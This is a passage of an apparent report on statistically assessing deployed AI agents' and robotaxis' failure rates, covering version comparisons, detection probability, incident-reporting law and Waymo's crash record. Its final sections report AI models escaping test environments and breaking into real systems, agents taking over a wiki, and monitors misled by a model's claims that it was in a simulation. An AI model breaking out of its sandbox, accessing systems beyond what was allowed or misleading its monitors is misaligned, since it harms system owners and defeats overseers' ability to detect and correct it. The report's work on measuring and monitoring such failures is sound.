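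In the paper's example, self-driving cars running version A have driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that they match human drivers. The table shows how many more miles version B must drive without a death to support the same conclusion. The other columns apply the formula to our agent, after 755,000 sessions with version A without an incident.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles, cars | Further clean sessions, agent | Clean sessions B would need if A had no record |
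|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none | 755,000 |
| 99% | 19 million | 206,000 | 862,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.93 million | 2.12 million |

If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's sessions count in full toward the number B needs. At 99% confidence, A's 755,000 sessions reduce that number by about 656,000, and at 80% they reduce it by only 189,000.

The worst-case prior explains the steep drop. With 80% confidence, it puts 70% probability on both versions exactly meeting the goal, 10% on both only just breaking the claim, and 20% on A almost never failing while B only just breaks the claim. A's clean record is evidence against both versions being bad, but it doesn't help rule out a nearly perfect A followed by a bad B. Only B's own sessions can rule that case out.

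At 80% confidence, B needs more clean miles than A did, even though A's record is supposed to help. According to the paper, this is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A met its goal but has no such direct belief about B. An assessor with good evidence about B itself, such as pre-release test results, may do better to state a belief about B than to rely on the comparison.

### When a good record for A counts against B

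If we are 99% confident that our agent's new version, B, is no worse than the old version, A, then B needs no clean sessions of its own while A's count of clean sessions is between about 1 million and 156 million. Above that range, B needs more clean sessions as A's count grows. It needs 1.4 million when A has completed 300 million, and 8.4 million when A has completed a billion.

The paper calls this stage "too good to be true". An agent that fails at exactly the goal rate of 1 in 100 million has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million sessions without an incident, while one that fails once in 10 billion has a 97% chance. A long record without incidents is therefore strong evidence that A is much better than its goal. In the worst-case prior, though, an A that good is always paired with a B that breaks the claim, so evidence that A is excellent also raises the probability of that pair.

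This pessimism about B is partly reasonable, because an excellent version is harder to match than a mediocre one. But B only has to meet the claim, and A's success is no reason to think it won't. The result comes from how little the assessor has said about B. An assessor who thinks B would probably meet the claim even if it were slightly worse than A should state that as a further belief, which would rule out much of the pessimism.

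The same calculation works when one version moves to a new setting. The paper's example is a car that has driven safely in one city and is about to move to another. The calculation requires the assessor's confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Our agent might similarly move from accounting firms to hospitals.

Moving from tests to real use is a similar change. *Adjusting Software Failure Rates that are Estimated from Test Data* notes that test data alone usually give a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate in the field, and proposes using earlier releases to estimate how much the test and field rates differ. This requires enough failures in both settings to compare, so it is more practical for minor faults in a telephone exchange than for harmful actions that occur at a rate of one in a million. A rate measured under observation also may not hold if the system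 or an attacker behaves differently when observed.

### Replacements that ought to be better

Regulators often accept comparisons between old and new systems. Littlewood and colleagues cite two examples: an American medical device can qualify for simpler approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a change to French railways must leave safety "at least equivalent". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that such arguments recur wherever someone has to accept, certify or license a critical system.

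Littlewood and colleagues ask what failure probability to expect from a system that replaces an older one. If the old system is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and the new one is certainly no worse, the worst case is 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case before any tests is about 1 in 10, because the remaining 10% has to allow for a system that might fail on every demand.

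Clean tests quickly remove most of that risk. If the assessor is also 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, a thousand clean tests of the new one bring its worst-case average failure rate down to 1.04 in 1,000. More tests barely help after that, because the worst case cannot fall below the old system's bound of 1 in 1,000. As with a single system, this floor disappears if the assessor believes the old system may have no faults. If the assessor puts that chance at 50%, the worst case after 10,000 clean tests is about 1 in 27,000. For a language model, the assessor could get part of the benefit by stating how likely the old version is to be much better than its bound.

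Their most surprising result is that a shortcut that seems cautious can be too optimistic after clean tests of B. The shortcut, for an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A, is to use everything they believe about A's failure rate as the prior for B.

For example, suppose A's rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 30 harmful actions per million sessions. The update leaves a rate of 0.1 unchanged but lowers a rate of 30 to 2, so B is never worse than A. Now B completes a million sessions without an incident. An agent with a rate of 30 would almost never do that, so an assessor who used A's prior would be practically certain that B's rate is 0.1. But the update has made a bad agent harder to detect, because an agent with a rate of 2 completes a million sessions without an incident 14% of the time. The correct probability that B breaks the claim is therefore 13%.

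All these methods need a figure for the confidence that B is no worse, and Littlewood and colleagues know of nobody who has stated one. They suggest that 50% is a cautious choice after an ordinary bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. For our agent, 50% would be useless because B would need 3.3 million clean sessions, more than the rule of three requires.

They think an added safety check can justify much higher confidence, because it stops some failures and leaves the rest of the system alone. But a component can meet its own specification more reliably and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. For our agent, 99% might be defensible after the developer adds a rule that blocks unapproved payments. It is hard to see what would justify 99% after a change of model, because the new model may fail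 in situations the old one handled well. In that case it seems best to treat the old record as background and count the new version's sessions from zero.

### Rates that drift

Some changes have no date. Customers gradually give the agent harder work, and attackers learn from one another. A non-homogeneous Poisson model allows for this by letting the failure rate λ(t) vary with the number of sessions so far, t, while incidents remain independent of each other. The count after N sessions still follows the Poisson formula, with an expected count of

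μ = ∫₀ᴺ λ(t) dt,

the area under the curve of the rate. The total count is therefore evidence only about the average rate over the record. An agent whose rate climbs steadily from zero to two per million over ten million sessions has the same expected count as one that stays at one per million throughout, but it is now twice as dangerous as its developer claims.

The timing of the incidents can show a change in the failure rate that the total count doesn't. Suppose the agent has four incidents in ten million sessions, after 6.2, 7.2, 9.1 and 9.5 million. That total is low enough to support the claim. But the average position of the incidents is 8 million. If the rate had been constant, each incident would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, and the average would have been that late or later only 1.7% of the time. The rate has probably risen, so the assessor would want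 to know the current rate.

One way to estimate the current rate is to use a moving window, which counts only the most recent sessions.

| Window | Incidents | Lower and upper bounds, per million | Claim of one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten million sessions | 4 | 0.14 to 0.92 | supported |
| Last three million | 3 | 0.27 to 2.58 | neither |
| Last million | 2 | 0.36 to 6.30 | neither |

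The full record gives the narrowest range, but much of it comes from sessions where the agent worked in easier conditions. The last million sessions are the most relevant, but they are compatible with any rate from a third of the claimed one to six times it. With so few incidents, no window gives an estimate that is both current and precise. The assessor also has to choose the window before seeing the incidents. Otherwise a critic can raise the estimate by starting the window just before a cluster of incidents, and the developer can lower it by starting just after one.

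Time windows work better when data are plentiful. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates a deployed prediction model in yearly windows, with the option of retraining it on the previous three years. Each prediction eventually turns out right or wrong, so a year of use provides a lot of evidence about the model's accuracy, but a year of an agent's use may contain only one serious incident.

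Discounting is a smoother alternative, in which older sessions count for less instead of dropping out all at once. The rate of discounting can look arbitrary, but for a clean record it follows from an assumption about how fast the failure rate can grow. Suppose it takes at least h sessions to double. Then h sessions ago the rate was at least half what it is now, so a clean session from that time is worth at least half a clean session today. One from 2h sessions ago is worth at least a quarter. Adding these up, N clean sessions are worth

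1.44h × (1 − 2^(−N/h))

current ones, and the claim needs three million.

| Fewest sessions in which the rate could double | Clean sessions needed to support the claim |
|---|---|
| rate can't grow | 3.0 million |
| 10 million | 3.4 million |
| 5 million | 3.9 million |
| 3 million | 5.1 million |
| 2 million | no number is enough |

The record's discounted value never exceeds 1.44h, however long the record is. If the failure rate could double in fewer than about 2.1 million sessions, old evidence loses value too quickly for incident-free use alone to support the claim. The formula assumes the rate grows gradually, so the assessor should start a new window at the date of any sudden change, such as an update or the arrival of a large new customer.

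Busy services have a large advantage because customers and attackers change over time, regardless of how many sessions a service runs. A service with ten million sessions a day reaches 2.1 million in about five hours, and few gradual changes would double the failure rate that quickly. A service with 10,000 a day needs about seven months. Its developer would have to argue that the failure rate can't double in that time, but new ways of attacking AI agents may well spread faster.

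## What if incidents or exposure are miscounted?

Every method so far assumes the record contains all the incidents and the right number of sessions. In practice, some harmful actions go unnoticed, some reports arrive late, and some counted sessions could never have produced an incident. Most of these errors make the agent look safer than it is.

### Incidents that nobody counts

The detection probability, d, is the chance that somebody notices, reports and counts an incident that happened. If incidents follow the Poisson model with a true rate of λ per session, and each has the same independent chance d of entering the record, then the counted incidents also follow the Poisson model. Their average over n sessions is

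d × λ × n.

The record therefore gives bounds on dλ, and the assessor has to divide them by d to get bounds on λ. If d is 20%, three million sessions with no recorded incidents support an upper bound of five harmful actions per million sessions. That is the same bound that 600,000 incident-free sessions would support if every incident were detected.

| Detection probability | Upper bound after 3 million clean sessions, per million | Clean sessions needed to support one per million | Counted incidents needed to reject it at 3 million sessions |
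|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 million | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 million | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 15 million | 3 |
| 5% | 20 | 60 million | 2 |

The last column assumes that the assessor knows d. With 20% detection, an agent that fails at the claimed rate would average only 0.6 counted incidents in three million sessions, so three are too many. An assessor who doesn't know d can still reject the claim after counting seven incidents, because missed incidents would only make the true total higher. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that d isn't too low.

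The value of d can also differ greatly between types of incident. A customer whose records have disappeared will probably notice the next morning, but one whose confidential files went to the wrong company may never find out. If the developer would learn of 90% of deletions and 2% of leaks, the overall d depends on the share of incidents that are leaks, which nobody knows. As with a change in the mix of work, the cautious choice is to assume that all incidents are of the type people notice least. Here that means a d of 2%, which gives an upper bound of 50 per million after three million clean sessions.

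### Estimating the detection probability

The most direct method is to plant harmful actions and see how many of them end up in the count. Suppose the developer's staff add 100 simulated harmful actions to the logs, and the monitoring catches 20. The best estimate of d is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 12.7% to 29.2%. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the assessor can allow 2.5% for d and 2.5% for the incident count. The factor for a clean record then rises from 3.0 to 3.7, and the upper bound is

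3.69 / (3,000,000 × 0.127) ≈ 9.7 per million,

nearly twice what it would be if d were known to be 20%. Planting 1,000 cases and catching 200 would reduce it to about 7.0.

Planted cases test only the steps they pass through. A simulated deletion in a log tests the log monitor, but not whether a real customer would notice the loss and complain. The people who write the cases may also think of the same harmful actions as the people who built the monitor. If so, the monitor will do worse on real incidents than on planted ones.

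Random audits don't require invented cases. Reviewers examine a random sample of sessions thoroughly and check how many of the incidents they find were already in the count. But serious incidents are so rare that even at five per million, a sample of 10,000 sessions has only a 5% chance of containing one. Reviewers can instead look for something more common, such as minor unauthorised actions. If they find 50, of which customers had reported 10, then d is about 20% for minor actions. It is probably higher for serious ones, since people complain more about serious harm, but it could be lower if an attacker was trying to hide what the agent did.

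A third method uses the overlap between two independent reporting channels. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch. Suppose customers report 40 minor incidents, a log monitor flags 50, and 10 appear on both lists. Customers reported 10 of the 50 incidents the monitor flagged, so their detection probability is about 20%, and their 40 reports imply about 200 incidents in total. Together, the two channels found 80 different incidents, so their combined detection probability is about 40%.

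This works only if an incident that one channel finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose there were 400 incidents, 300 of which neither channel could detect. Of the other 100, customers report 40 and the monitor flags 50, with 20 on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of 100 incidents and a combined detection probability of 70%, but the true probability is 17.5%. Channels often miss the same incidents, so it seems safer to treat an estimate from overlap as an upper limit on d.

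### Late and false reports

A session from yesterday is weaker evidence than one from last year because a report about it may not have arrived yet. The assessor can correct for this by weighting each session by the chance that an incident in it would have been reported by now. Suppose reporting delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of four weeks. A service with 100,000 sessions a week completes three million in 30 weeks, but these count as only about 2.6 million. If no incidents have been reported, the upper bound is then 1.15 per million sessions instead of 1.00.

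The same delay matters far more for a busy service. At ten million sessions a day, the agent completes three million in about seven hours, but by then only about 1 in 190 incidents would have been recorded. Supporting the claim would take a little over four days and about 42 million clean sessions. A simpler precaution is to leave out recent sessions, along with any incidents in them, until nearly all reports about them should be in. Without a correction like this, the latest weeks will always look safest, and a moving window will show an improvement when nothing has changed.

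False reports have the opposite effect. If they arrive at a rate of f per session, the average count is

(dλ + f) × n.

If customers wrongly blame the agent for serious harm in one session out of 100,000, three million sessions will produce about 30 false reports, compared with three real incidents at the claimed rate. The number of false reports varies by five or six from one record to the next, which is more than the number of real incidents, so subtracting 30 from the total wouldn't give a reliable count. Somebody has to check each report against the logs. This is feasible when reports are few, but every real incident that reviewers wrongly dismiss lowers d.

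### Counts without exposure

Overstating exposure has the same effect as missing incidents. If a million of the three million sessions were automated tests with no access to customers' data, the true exposure is two million sessions and the upper bound is 1.5 per million. The incidents and the sessions must also come from the same customers. A developer might count every session but hear about incidents only from customers with a support contract. If those customers run a quarter of the sessions, only 750,000 belong in the calculation, and the upper bound is four per million.

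Public incident databases usually have no exposure figures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites counts from Stanford University's annual AI Index report of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Without exposure figures, this 2.4-fold growth doesn't show that AI systems became more dangerous to use. If use tripled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by about a fifth. If journalists also became twice as likely to report any given incident, the true rate fell by about 60%.

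Williams and Scurrell call these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious incidents. That is plausible, but missing the same proportion every year would leave the growth rate unchanged, and the counts can't show whether the proportion stayed the same. The monitoring figures they cite are more informative about detection. Fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they run, and only 9% of small firms do, so a small firm's lack of recorded incidents is hardly evidence of safety.

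### What reporting laws require

The EU AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. Under one of them, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can submit an incomplete report and complete it later. The deadlines start when the provider or the company using the system becomes aware of the incident, so an incident that nobody notices goes unreported.

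Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers no systems yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* explains that the rules defining high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A Council of the EU document on the proposed postponement notes that the article on classification has no effect until then.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

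California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. The US federal crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, the most serious within five days.

None of these provisions requires a company to report how much its system was used, so a regulator could receive every report it is owed and still be unable to calculate a failure rate. Regulators would need regular usage figures from every company the rules cover. Adding usage figures to incident reports wouldn't be enough, because a company with no incidents sends no reports, and its usage would be missing from the total.

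### How many reports are missing?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used software to search the records of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for evidence that companies had done the reporting and monitoring set out in EU and US frameworks. They took the incidents from the 1,365 records in the public AI Incident Database, after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases outside their subject. They found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 of the EU AI Act relevant. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the rest.

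The 82.9% isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because Article 73 didn't yet apply when almost all of these incidents happened, and a report sent privately to a regulator might never appear in a news story. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish a lack of public evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance.

The 5% is also not an estimate of d, because public databases seldom include incidents that companies found and fixed quietly, and they omit incidents that nobody found. The first gap makes internal monitoring look worse than it is. If a developer caught 90% of its incidents and published none of those, the sample could include only incidents that the developer missed.

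Mumtaz and colleagues also found evidence of at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. But their software used how an incident was discovered as one of its signs of monitoring, so part of this gap was inevitable. The study supports the claim that outsiders find many incidents more strongly than the claim that monitoring improves compliance. A count of our agent's incidents based only on the developer's own monitoring may therefore miss many that customers or journalists know about.

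### Testing with reports alone

Sometimes the assessor has user reports but doesn't know what fraction of incidents they represent. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such reports can still reveal whether some group suffers more harm than average. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

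If customers in hospitals run 10% of our agent's sessions but send 30% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of three. This could be because the agent harms them more often or because they are readier to report harm. Dai and colleagues therefore need an assumption about reporting. Let β be the factor by which a group is overrepresented, and let b be the most by which its ratio of reports to real incidents could exceed the average ratio. Then

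relative risk ≥ β / b.

If hospitals send at most twice as many reports per incident as the average customer, their true incident rate is at least 1.5 times the average. The overall reporting rate cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require it. This still holds if some reports are false, as long as b accounts for them.

Dai and colleagues use sequential tests because reports arrive one at a time, including a betting-based test of the hypothesis that a group's share of reports is within the allowed limit. They test many groups at once, so they make the threshold for each group stricter.

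The researchers first applied the tests to real American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. With a limit of twice a group's share of vaccinations, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. They knew beforehand which illness to look for, and they had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations from separate figures for age and sex.

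Their second example used data on 183,000 rejected mortgage applications, with simulated complaints, to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With a limit of 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who was most likely to complain. The groups it flagged first had a true relative risk of about 1.7. A faster test, whose error rate is only approximate, did much worse when the applicants in the worst financial health complained most. In that case, it flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

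These tests measure only differences between groups, so they can't check the developer's claim. If the agent were harming every kind of customer a hundred times more often than claimed, no group would stand out. The tests also need dozens or hundreds of reports, so they suit minor harms better than serious ones. They could still help after an update. Dai and colleagues suggest using batches of a medicine as groups, and a developer could use versions of its agent in the same way. If the new version runs 20% of the sessions and receives half the complaints, it may well be faulty, although customers may also complain more readily about anything new.

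### Changing what counts as an incident

When only a few incidents separate one verdict from another, how a single case is classified can change the verdict. Suppose the agent has completed three million sessions, and its one possible incident is a deletion that the customer repaired from a backup. The repair cost $4,000 in fees and $8,000 in staff time, and the claim covers losses above $10,000. The record supports the claim only if staff time is excluded, because including it makes the deletion an incident. Similarly, if six incidents are too few to reject the claim but seven are enough, a critic can reject it by counting one blocked attempt as the seventh.

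Downgrading incidents has the same effect as failing to detect them. An agent with twice the claimed failure rate has only a 1 in 400 chance of a clean record over three million sessions. If reviewers have a 50% chance of excusing each incident, that chance rises to 1 in 20. Even honest reviewers may do this, because knowing that a borderline case will decide the verdict can change how they judge it.

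Legal definitions leave similar room for argument. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include those that lead to a death or to "serious harm to property", and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. In 2026 OpenAI reported to the European Commission that its agents had taken over a little-used German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the event doesn't clearly meet the definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. OpenAI also reported a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into some systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. If companies read the definition broadly one year and narrowly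 the next, the number of reports could fall without any change in safety.

A definition can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 for considering only single systems and single occurrences. One of its examples is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without agreement between sellers. Our agent could cost one customer $500 in each of a hundred sessions. The total loss would be $50,000, but no session would pass the $10,000 threshold, so the incident count would stay at zero.

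A kind of harm that nobody had foreseen can be a good reason to change the definition of an incident. The assessor then has to apply the new definition to the whole record, including sessions that had no incidents under the old one. If the old logs lack the detail for that, exposure for the new claim starts on the day the developer began recording what the new definition requires.

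## What do the records of deployed systems support?

To apply these methods to a real system, an assessor needs a count of incidents and the exposure over which they occurred. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes both. It reports the miles its cars have driven without a human driver in each city and links the crashes it counts to federal crash reports, so outsiders can recalculate the crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles.

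### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo counts a crash as serious if a police report records that anyone involved died or suffered an incapacitating injury. It reports 94.82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55. That works out to three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

After three incidents, the exact Poisson bounds on Waymo's rate are 3 and 29 serious crashes per billion miles, compared with a human benchmark of about 213. The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have serious crashes at most a fifth as often as human drivers. It doesn't support "at most a tenth as often", because the upper bound is 13% of the human rate. The headline reduction of 95% is a best estimate, and the true reduction could be as small as 87%.

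Clustering can't explain this result. Even if serious crashes always came in groups of ten, cars that crashed at the human rate would have only a 0.3% chance of fewer than four serious crashes over this distance.

The evidence is much weaker in some cities than in others. The crash counts and expected counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, rates and mileage.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Observed | Upper bound, relative to the human rate |
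|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 1.6 |
| All | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 0.13 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence that its cars match human drivers is strong in Los Angeles, just sufficient in Austin and insufficient in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) first published results for Atlanta in June, after 5.4 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes and its cars had none. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result, and the upper bound on Waymo's crash rate was 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious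 crash to support the claim that its cars match human drivers there.

Data on more common crashes supported a conclusion in Atlanta much sooner. Over the same 5.4 million miles, human drivers would have had about 15 crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo's cars had 94% fewer. Waymo announced statistically significant results in Atlanta based on these crashes and on injuries of any severity. These results are good evidence about serious crashes only if serious crashes tend to fall along with the more common ones, which seems likely but is an extra assumption.

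### Deaths

Deaths are roughly twenty times rarer than serious crashes, so the same mileage provides much less evidence about them. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. But its serious category includes fatal crashes, so at most three of its counted crashes were fatal.

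If none of them was, the upper bound is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. If all three were, with one death each, the bounds are 0.30 and 2.86. Either way, the data neither support nor reject the claim that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers. The comparison is rough because the national rate is from 2013 and covers freeways and country roads. Waymo advises against using national averages for reasons like these.

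If there have been no deaths, Waymo needed only about one more week without one to support the claim, at its pace of over four million miles a week. Supporting a death rate of at most a fifth of the human rate would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death, a total Waymo would need more than five more years to reach at that pace.

With conservative Bayesian inference, the answer depends almost entirely on whether anyone has died. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 271.3 million miles without a death, this assessor's guaranteed confidence in the claim is 99.4%, but a single death would reduce it to nearly zero.

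Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of one of the cars. It avoided every crash when it replaced the car that had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other car. This supports some initial confidence in the cars, though a simulation of past human crashes can't include mistakes that only a self-driving car would make.

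### Does fault matter?

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Counting only the crashes its cars caused would give a total between zero and three. If the total were zero, the upper bound would fall from 29 to 11 per billion miles, but that figure would have no fair human benchmark. Perhaps only one driver is to blame in a typical two-car crash, so excluding the crashes Waymo's cars didn't cause, without doing the same for human drivers, could halve Waymo's count even if its cars drove exactly like people.

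Less severe crashes suggest how much difference fault might make. Of about 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. These were only 48% less frequent than with human drivers, while injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent. If most of those 88 happened because another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, a count of only the crashes that were Waymo's fault would be far lower.

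Waymo declines to publish who was at fault in its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. It points instead to insurance claims, which come closer to measuring liability. A study found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The count of all crashes seems more useful for deciding whether to allow robotaxis on a street, since a car that stops unexpectedly can be dangerous even if the driver who hits it is legally to blame.

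### The insurance institute's check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. It removed hundreds of duplicates, along with events in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash took place.

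That left 736 crashes, many of them trivial. Until 2025, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers often don't report even injuries. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 met this standard, including 89 that involved Waymo's cars. In 64 of those, the car was driving without a human at the wheel.

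Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in this period, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, they would have had about 200. The bounds on Waymo's rate are 26% and 39% of the human rate. The result depends on the researchers' judgement about each crash, but they would have to have wrongly excluded more than a hundred Waymo crashes before the record stopped supporting the claim that the cars match human drivers.

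In Austin, where Waymo began limited service in 2024, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS notes that the sample was relatively small. If the rate were based on five crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2 times the human one, so the result is no evidence that the cars drive worse than humans there. Waymo's later figures for the city, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

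IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any of the other companies. Cruise had 50 crashes that people would have reported and Zoox had ten, but federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS concludes that the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Disputes about the benchmark

Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that companies must report every crash involving an alleged injury or an airbag, that its sensors detect even minor contact, and that the regulator can investigate discrepancies. A serious crash can still be missing from the latest figures, because Waymo marks the crash's severity as unknown until it has the police report. But even if the true count were 45 instead of three, the record would support the claim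 that Waymo matches human drivers.

The choice of benchmark could matter more than missing crashes. For serious crashes, the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate by a factor of more than seven before the record stopped supporting the claim. The objections below therefore cast more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its existence.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a federal estimate, and Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmark for serious crashes this way, so this objection doesn't affect the figure of 58.

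The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Someone who wants a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive driver needs a benchmark with a lower crash rate, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. Its closest substitute for a stricter benchmark is a comparison of its insurance claims with those for newer cars, which still shows reductions of 86% in property damage claims and 90% in injury claims.

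According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), another limit is that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo excludes freeways from both sides of the comparison and weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow. The record therefore supports a claim about surface streets in these cities, but not about snowy freeways.

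Comparing crash rates measured in different units can also mislead. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate is comparable only to the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate instead would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

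The most serious limitation may be that Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. Waymo says that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total. The latest period can be checked by subtracting one data release from the next. Waymo's figures to March 2026, which cover 220.6 million miles, also imply three serious crashes, so the following 50.7 million miles apparently added none. Human drivers would have had at least eight over that distance. These miles alone support the claim, with an upper bound on Waymo's rate below two fifths of the human rate, though some police reports may still have been outstanding.

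### Incidents in Anthropic's tests

AI developers have detailed logs of how much their agents do, but what they publish is harder to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic's July 2026 review at least gave both an incident count and an exposure, reporting three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems across about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs.

In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

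| Exposure used | Incidents | Bounds, per million | Claim of one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, 141,000 runs | 3 | 5.8 to 55 | rejected |
| Wider search, 481 million transcripts | 4 | 0.003 to 0.019 | supported |

The exposures differ by a factor of about 3,400, enough to turn a rejected claim into a supported one. The first suits a failure-rate claim better, because Anthropic chose runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Most transcripts in the wider search had no sign of internet access, so few could have contained this kind of incident. But all the runs in the first search were exercises in which Claude was told to attack a target and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so neither exposure can be used to test our developer's claim about office work.

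The wider search also doesn't show how many incidents Anthropic missed. It found all four already known incidents, but that result is compatible with a detection probability as low as 47%. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three July incidents. The monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in Claude's written reasoning caught two and missed the third, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. Catching two out of three is compatible with a detection probability of 14%.

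Detection was slow. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April, and Anthropic found all three in a review that began on 23 July.

### The October report

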